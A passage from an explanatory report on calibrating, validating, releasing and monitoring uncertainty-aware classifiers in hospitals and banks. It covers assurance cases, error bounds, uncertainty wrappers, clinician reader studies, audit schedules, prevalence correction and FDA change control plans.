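| Any calibration measure | 19 | ECE of 0.08 on internal data and 0.17 under changed conditions |
| Risk-coverage curve | 14 | Area of 0.031 |
| Test at a new centre | 27 | Accuracy 6.4 percentage points lower |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, or expected calibration error (ECE), was about twice as large under changed conditions. The comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different studies, and the changes ranged from a different make of scanner to artificial noise. Recalibrating with temperature scaling cut the ECE by a median of 56%, and ensembles had the lowest ECE in five direct comparisons.

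The best systems had an error rate below 1% at 80% coverage, which Lundström-Imanov and Günalp consider low enough for a specialist to review only the other 20%. But 44 of the 78 studies used the same public image collection or versions of it, and its images come from only two hospitals. Twelve studies covered products authorized for sale in the United States or Europe, and only four of those studies reported the calibration and referral results that the product's intended use required.

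### Thresholds that fail in production

A confidence threshold can let through many more errors in use than it did in development. The study of cancer origins measured this effect in networks trained on samples of original tumours and tested on other data, which included tumours that had spread and cancer types missing from the training set. For the cancer types the networks had learned, accuracy was about 97% on the original kind of data and 80% to 82% on the new data.

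The researchers then chose uncertainty thresholds that gave an accuracy between 97.5% and 99% on the development data, and applied the same thresholds to the new data. The accuracy of a single ordinary network fell by an average of 9.2%. A hospital that set its threshold for 98.5% accuracy would therefore see its error rate rise from 1.5% to about 11%. The best method combined dropout with limits on each layer similar to SNGP's. Its accuracy fell by 4.3%, which would still roughly quadruple the hospital's error rate.

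This would not have been visible on a curve drawn only from the new data. The team measured how well each method ranked its errors using an area similar to the one under a risk-coverage curve, and all four methods scored between 93.2% and 93.7%. They differed mainly in how overconfident they became. An overconfident network may still rank its answers well, but more of its wrong answers pass a fixed threshold. Testers should therefore mark the development threshold on the new curve and report the error rate and coverage at that point.

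The problem may not show up in the number of referrals either. Suppose a classifier decides 80% of cases in development with a 2% error rate, but at a new hospital it decides 78% with an 8% error rate. The staff would notice almost no change in their workload, while undetected errors would rise from 16 to 62 per 1,000 patients. The hospital can detect this increase only by checking cases with known outcomes. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 2%, it would need to check about 150 randomly chosen cases that the classifier decided and find no errors.

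### Limits of stress tests

A stress test covers only the changes that its designers thought of and had data for. A classifier that works on blurred pictures of castings may still fail on a new alloy. Changes can also occur together, as when a clinic with older patients installs a new scanner, and a classifier that handles each change separately may not handle both at once.

Artificial damage to test inputs also leaves the mix of cases unchanged. Blurring scans therefore can't reveal the errors that arise when a classifier moves from a specialist hospital to a screening programme, where the disease is much rarer.

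Passing at a few sites is also weak evidence that a classifier will pass at the next one. A classifier that fails at 63% of all hospitals would still have a 5% chance of passing at three randomly chosen ones. With five hospitals, the failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of passing at all of them is 45%, and it takes 59 hospitals to bring that failure rate down to 5%. Few suppliers can test at that many sites, so each hospital still needs its own test.

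## Deciding on release and checking after it

After a hospital tests a classifier on its own patients, it must decide whether the results are good enough to put the classifier into use. Safety engineers make such decisions with an assurance case, also called a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

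### An assurance case for one claim

Suppose a hospital has a retinal classifier that refers doubtful scans to a specialist. The hospital wants to claim that, at this site, the model is wrong on at most 1% of the scans it classifies without referral. During a trial in which nobody acts on the model's answers, specialists read 2,000 randomly chosen scans that it would not have referred, and find 10 errors. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.85%, using the exact binomial formula known as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

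The choice of formula can change the decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds to set referral thresholds for language models, and also gives a simpler one:

observed error rate + √(log(1/γ) / 2n),

where n is the number of accepted cases and 1 − γ is the confidence level. For the hospital this gives 3.2%, so the same data would fail. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns none, and a hospital should be ready to accept that answer too.

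A smaller test allows almost no errors. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists exact upper bounds on the error rate at 90% confidence. With no errors in 300 cases the bound is 0.8%, and one error raises it to 1.3%.

The bound of 0.85% covers only errors that the test could reveal. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to add two other sources of error. The researchers, from the German software institute Fraunhofer IESE, assume the worst in both cases: the model is wrong about every input outside its intended scope, and every wrong label in the test data hides an error. If 0.1% of the hospital's cases are out of scope and 0.1% of its labels are wrong, the total is

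(0.0085 + 0.001) × (1 − 0.001) + 0.001 ≈ 0.0105.

The claim fails at 1.05%, although the error rate in the test was only half the permitted rate. The hospital could have a second specialist check the labels, or refer more scans and repeat the test on new scans.

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car's stop-sign detector, which may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. A test on 100,000 images shows this with 99.99% confidence only if the detector misses fewer than 149 signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. A monitor that catches some of the misses raises the limit, but one that catches 85 out of about 200 can be credited with catching only 30%, because the sample is small.

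They give no numerical credit to general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They credit simple checks, such as using GPS to detect that the car has left the country it was tested in. A hospital can similarly check the patient's age and the scanner model, and a factory can check which supplier a casting came from.

The table sets out the hospital's case, with a doubt that a reviewer should raise about each part.

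| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes few errors within its scope | 10 errors in 2,000 random scans | The scans are independent | Did some patients contribute two scans? |
| The test labels are correct | Second reading of a sample | The readers worked independently | Could they see the model's answer? |
| Few cases are out of scope | A year of patient and scanner records | Next year will be similar | Is the hospital about to buy a new scanner? |
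| The hospital uses the version it tested | Version log and a repeat test on its own computers | Nothing changes after the test | Can the supplier update the software remotely? |
| The claim will stay true | A plan for regular audits | Staff will carry them out | Who can switch the model off? |

Assurance 2.0, a framework for writing such cases, calls these doubts defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists them among the framework's ways of handling uncertainty. One defeater can be enough to invalidate a claim. If the 2,000 scans came from both eyes of 1,000 patients, and the model was always either right about both eyes or wrong about both, the hospital has only 1,000 independent cases, with 5 errors. The bound then rises from 0.85% to 1.05%, before any allowance for bad labels and out-of-scope cases.

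A reviewer should also question the claim itself, because it treats a missed disease and a false alarm alike, so all 10 errors could be missed diseases. If the model decides only half the cases, a supplier can halve the apparent error rate by reporting errors as a share of all cases. Kläs and colleagues recommend arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, in addition to meeting the numerical target. A hospital that meets its 1% limit should still halve its errors if it can do so at little expense.

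### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a procedure for building such a case while the model is being developed. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model.
2. Turn them into requirements that developers can test.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
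5. Verify the model with data that the developers have not used.
6. Install it, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

Each stage comes with a template for the argument and a list of documents that should support it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for automatic braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence in all. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one.

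For the retinal classifier, the first stage would record which scanners the hospital may use and whether a specialist checks the model's answers. In the fifth stage, the case must include evidence that the model's verifiers worked independently of its developers. In the sixth, the team predicts the kinds of errors the model will make, logs them, and designs the system to remain safe when they occur. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in use. They also give the example of a retinal system that, for a six-month trial, advises clinicians who can override it.

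AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether 1% is low enough. A hospital could also fill in every template with weak evidence. The method is most useful for finding missing steps, such as an assumption about lighting or patients that nobody has arranged to monitor.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The hospital's 1% is an average, and the risk may be much higher for some scans. Fraunhofer IESE's uncertainty wrapper estimates the risk under different conditions without changing the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works. Developers choose factors that affect input quality, such as rain or a dirty lens for a car's camera. A decision tree uses these factors to sort cases into groups with similar error rates. The developers then count each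 group's errors on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. Another part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the input is out of scope.

The table shows an invented wrapper for the retinal classifier.

| Group | Calibration scans | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image, wide pupil | 3,000 | 9 | 0.30% | 0.6% |
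| Sharp image, narrow pupil | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 1.6% |
| Blurred image | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

With a 1% limit, the model may decide alone only in the first group. The second group has a lower observed error rate, but 400 scans are too few to show that the true rate is below 1%. That group would also qualify with about 660 scans and still only one error.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty wrappers on four small networks that identify types of white blood cell. They used data from 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 measurements per donor. The wrappers gave a range for the share of each cell type in a sample, and the ranges were usually wider where the networks' estimates were visibly wrong.

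Three samples show how a laboratory could use this warning. In one, the network was right and the human labels were inaccurate. In another, two groups of cells overlapped, so the laboratory would need a new blood sample or different chemical markers. In the third, the network was wrong and a technician would have to sort the cells by hand.

The range for the third sample was also too narrow, despite the 99% confidence level. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because cells from one donor are not independent. The calibration set had 2.3 million measurements but only 33 donors, so the bounds were calculated as if there were far more independent evidence than there was. All the donors were healthy, so the study did not test the wrappers on people with immune disorders, whom such blood tests are meant to diagnose.

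Decision trees can also make the stated uncertainty jump suddenly. For example, a pedestrian detector's uncertainty might change sharply when a person moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. Random forests were the most promising, but all five were slower and harder to interpret than decision trees.

### Five kidney disease classifiers that failed a checklist

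Some researchers use a checklist of pass marks instead of a full argument. Eniolade applied such a checklist to five classifiers for chronic kidney disease in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (May 2026). The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing.

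The external test used 97 patients from a Boston hospital, of whom 23 (23.7%) had the disease. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and urine sugar, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian training data. The table lists each result for India first, then Boston. The prediction sets had a target coverage of 90%, and the checklist had a maximum of 16 points.

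| Classifier | AUROC | ECE | Sets containing the true class | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.000 → 0.485 | 0.022 → 0.761 | 80% → 24% | 4 |
| Random forest | 1.000 → 0.507 | 0.000 → 0.753 | 97% → 21% | 4 |
| XGBoost | 1.000 → 0.579 | 0.007 → 0.680 | 97% → 23% | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 → 0.483 | 0.015 → 0.755 | 92% → 22% | 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.000 → 0.477 | 0.016 → 0.753 | 98% → 25% | 4 |

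The perfect AUROCs in India are weak evidence because the test included only 23 healthy people. A model that gave no false alarms among them could still give false alarms for 12% of healthy people in general. The ECEs are also too favourable because Eniolade chose the best version of each model, with or without recalibration, on the same 61 patients used to measure the ECEs.

With 60 calibration patients, the coverage is uncertain too, and could easily be anywhere from 82% to 96%, even on similar patients. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single predictor for small datasets.

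None of this explains why the classifiers ranked the Boston patients no better than chance. Eniolade blames the lower share of sick patients, the missing inputs and an Indian dataset that was too easy. But a lower share of sick patients doesn't by itself change the AUROC, and it can't account for the size of the calibration error. A model that gave every Boston patient the Indian rate of 62.5% would be wrong by 39 percentage points, while the measured errors were 68 to 76 points.

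The logistic regression seems to have predicted kidney disease for every patient. Each of its prediction sets contained one class, and 23.7% of the sets were correct, which is exactly the share of patients with the disease. This is odd because Eniolade used blood creatinine to decide which Boston patients had kidney disease, and creatinine was also an input to the classifiers.

A fault in matching the two sets of records is therefore a likely cause. The Indian records list blood urea, while the Boston ones list blood urea nitrogen, which is less than half as large for the same patient. Eniolade describes no conversion. A mismatch in albumin could have caused larger errors. The Indian dataset grades albumin in urine from 0 to 5, with high grades indicating disease, while a healthy person's blood contains about 4 grams per decilitre. If the Boston values came from blood tests, healthy patients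 would have looked seriously ill. A hospital with such results should check its data conversion before concluding that the model is at fault.

Eniolade calls the Boston data a stress test rather than a validation, and notes that the publisher released the data for workshops and software development. Testing on so few patients can reveal failures, but the sample is too small to estimate how well the classifiers would work in a clinic.

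The checklist gives two points for meeting a criterion, one for coming within 20% of it and none otherwise.

| Criterion | Pass mark | Classifiers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on external data | AUROC of at least 0.85 | 0 |
| Calibration on external data | ECE of at most 0.10 | 0 |
| Change in ECE | At most 0.05 | 0 |
| Coverage on external data | At least 90% | 0 |
| Change in coverage | At most 5 percentage points | 0 |
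| External prediction sets with exactly one class | At least 70% | 4 |
| Largest gap in ECE between subgroups | Below 0.05 | 0 |
| Public code and methods | Automatic | 5 |

Eniolade was right to fix the criteria before the analysis and to require external data, but the scoring is unsound. Every classifier got two points for the public code, which is not evidence about its predictions. Four got two more for naming a single class, although about three quarters of those answers were wrong. Eniolade acknowledges that this criterion is meaningless without coverage. Adding up points also lets a strong result offset a dangerous one, so a classifier could fail both external calibration and external coverage and still score 12.

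Some pass marks are too strict for a sample of 97 patients. By the earlier ten-bin approximation, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.10 on this sample, so it would fail about half the time. The age groups, with 55 and 42 patients, were too small to measure a gap of 0.05. A better checklist would require a pass on every safety criterion, replace fixed ECE limits with confidence intervals, and add the error rate and number of referrals at the threshold the hospital will use. It should also include a test of the staff who will read the output.

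### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

A calibrated probability can still fail to improve a decision if a doctor ignores or misreads it, but one trial found a clear benefit from showing pharmacists how confident an AI was. In that trial, described in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 30 pharmacists checked images of filled prescriptions, 100 with AI help and 100 without. The AI's advice was right 79% of the time. Half the pharmacists saw only the advice, and half also saw the AI's confidence. According to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, the confidence display generally led to faster decisions and protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. Advice without the display slowed pharmacists down, and they were less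 accurate when that advice was wrong.

Other studies found smaller or less relevant effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's certainty rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was not. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed AI outlines of the disease in 39 seconds with an uncertainty display and 45 seconds without it, and they trusted the AI more with the display. But greater trust and speed are improvements only if the doctors still notice the AI's mistakes.

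*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* found no clear effect on diagnostic accuracy from an exercise meant to help physicians judge when to trust a diagnostic AI. The ten physicians who did the exercise made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the ten who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 20 physicians, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

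Confidence scores can do harm when they are too low or too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in two experiments that people often disregarded an underconfident AI, so it improved their accuracy less. Trusting an AI too much can be worse. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

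How uncertainty is displayed also matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, another review, reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret uncertainty and may ignore it. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, some users found a plot of the AI's probabilities hard to understand, though one pharmacist's trust grew quickly after they saw more examples. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use a prediction set. A set that contains "harmless mole" and "melanoma" doesn't show which is more likely.

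These studies tested medical professionals, so a bank or factory should run its own test with loan officers or inspectors. The FDA advises medical device manufacturers to consider how the human and the AI perform together. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares how the same kind of user performs with and without the software. The FDA also recommends checking whether users consistently receive, understand and correctly apply the information.

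The share of wrong advice in the test can decide its result. The table gives invented accuracy figures for radiologists.

| Help given | AI is right | AI is wrong | Overall, 5% wrong advice | Overall, 30% wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 70% | 91% | 85% |
| Answer only | 97% | 40% | 94% | 80% |
| Answer and confidence | 96% | 60% | 94% | 85% |

The AI appears harmful if 30% of its advice is wrong, as in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and helpful if 5% is wrong. Displaying its confidence makes a large difference in the first case and almost none in the second. A hospital should therefore include enough wrong advice in its test to measure the effect, report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and weight them by the error rate it expects in practice.

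### Outcomes that arrive late or never

After release, the hospital or bank has to check whether its classifier is still calibrated, often before all the outcomes are known. A bank that predicts defaults within a year would have to wait a year for complete results, but it can get an earlier warning by comparing new loans with older ones at the same age. Suppose its model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year, and past records show that 40% of these defaults happen in the first six months. Among 1,000 new loans, the bank should see about 8 defaults by then. If it sees 14, the projected rate for the year is 3.5%. If the 2% prediction were correct and the timing of defaults had not changed, a result this high would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

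Some decisions prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. For example, a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Suppose its model correctly gives 1,000 applicants a 10% default risk, and loan officers approve 600 of them after phone calls that reveal information the model doesn't use. If 36 of the 600 default, the bank sees a 6% default rate and might conclude that the model's estimate should be lowered from 10% to 6%. If it then approved all such applicants automatically, about 100 per 1,000 would default instead of the 60 it expected.

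A bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. Where lending rules allow it, the bank can approve a small random sample of these applicants and limit the size of their loans. With 40 loans of 1,000 each, a 16% default rate and a 60% loss on default, the experiment would cost about 3,800. Factories can run a similar check more cheaply by cutting open a random sample of scrapped parts to see how many were sound.

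### Signals without labels, and random audits

A site can look for warning signs without knowing outcomes by tracking average confidence, the share of referrals, the mix of predicted classes and the input values. The FDA lists causes of declining performance that a manufacturer should watch for, including changes in patients or disease prevalence, missing or duplicate data, and changes in how people use the device. It warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated.

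These signals can't reveal every problem. In a recession, applicants with the same income and debts as last year may default twice as often. Their inputs and scores look the same, so only outcomes can show the change. The signals can also change when accuracy doesn't, as may happen when a new camera alters every image. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitoring systems typically report only whether a limit has been violated. A hospital that receives such an alarm knows to investigate, but not whether its error rate is now 1.2% or 12%.

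To measure that rate, the hospital needs to audit randomly chosen cases that the model decided alone, including the most confident ones. If specialists read only the referred scans, they will never see the errors the model made in those cases. The auditors should not see the model's answer first, because it could influence theirs.

Suppose the hospital audits 300 such scans every three months and raises an alarm if it finds five or more errors. The table shows how often it would raise an alarm.

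| True error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 3% | 95% |

The rule seldom raises a false alarm at the original error rate of 0.5%, and it usually detects a rise to 3% within three months. But it often misses a rise to 2%, which is twice the limit. The hospital can audit more scans or combine the results of several quarters, though combining them delays the alarm.

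The response should depend on the fault, and the hospital should write it down before release.

| What the hospital finds | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Fault in the data supply | Stop automatic decisions and repair it |
| Risks too high or too low overall, with good ranking | Different share of sick patients | Correct the scores and test again |
| Worse ranking | New kinds of cases, or inputs that have changed meaning | Refer more cases and consider retraining |
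| Too many errors in the audit | Not yet known | Refer all cases until staff find the cause |

The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks also mentions overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output. A bank can use one while it investigates, for example by raising all default probabilities by a quarter. It should set an end date for the overlay, which may otherwise hide the need to replace the model.

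### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the share of sick patients has changed, the hospital can correct the scores without retraining. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new to the old prevalence odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)],

where π₁ is the prevalence for which the model was built and π₂ is the prevalence where it is used. Suppose a model built at 10% prevalence gives a patient a score of 0.50 in a population where 2% have the disease. The old odds are 1. The prevalence odds are 0.0204 now and were 0.1111 before, so the new odds are 0.184, and the corrected probability is 0.184/1.184, or about 0.16. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.62, and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.02.

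The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence. It also assumes that sick and healthy patients each resemble their counterparts in the original data. This second assumption often fails when a model moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme, where the disease is rarer and milder. The hospital then needs local outcomes to recalibrate the model.

The new prevalence is also an estimate. If 20 of 1,000 local patients have the disease, the true prevalence could plausibly be between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the corrected score between 0.10 and 0.22. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 15% can't be sure whether this patient is above that threshold.

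This formula could not have fixed the kidney classifiers. Correcting for the fall in prevalence from 62.5% to 23.7% would lower a score of 0.99 only to 0.95 and would not have changed the ranking of the patients.

### Recalibrating an authorized medical device

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can't always change its device's scores as soon as monitoring reveals a problem, because some changes to an authorized device need a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. In draft guidance, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider such a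 plan as a way to respond to declining performance.

A plan for recalibrating a device that predicts disease risk might contain these invented terms:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Average predicted risk differs from the observed rate by more than a fifth, after allowing for chance |
| Permitted change | The two numbers in Platt scaling; the network stays the same |
| Data | 2,000 new patients, at least 200 of them with the disease, half for fitting and half for testing |
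| Pass mark | Better log loss, and no meaningful loss of sensitivity overall or in listed subgroups |
| If the test fails | Keep the old version, warn users and investigate |
| After the change | New version number, updated performance figures and a way to restore the old version |

The plan also has to cover the alert threshold, because a hospital that keeps its threshold at 10% after the change may get twice as many alerts, or half as many. If each hospital will have its own correction, the plan should specify this and require a separate test at each site.

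A plan like this would not allow the manufacturer to add a second disease, extend the device to children or replace the network. It also does not require the manufacturer to recalibrate when the device fails a hospital's audit, so the hospital should include that requirement and a deadline in the purchase contract.
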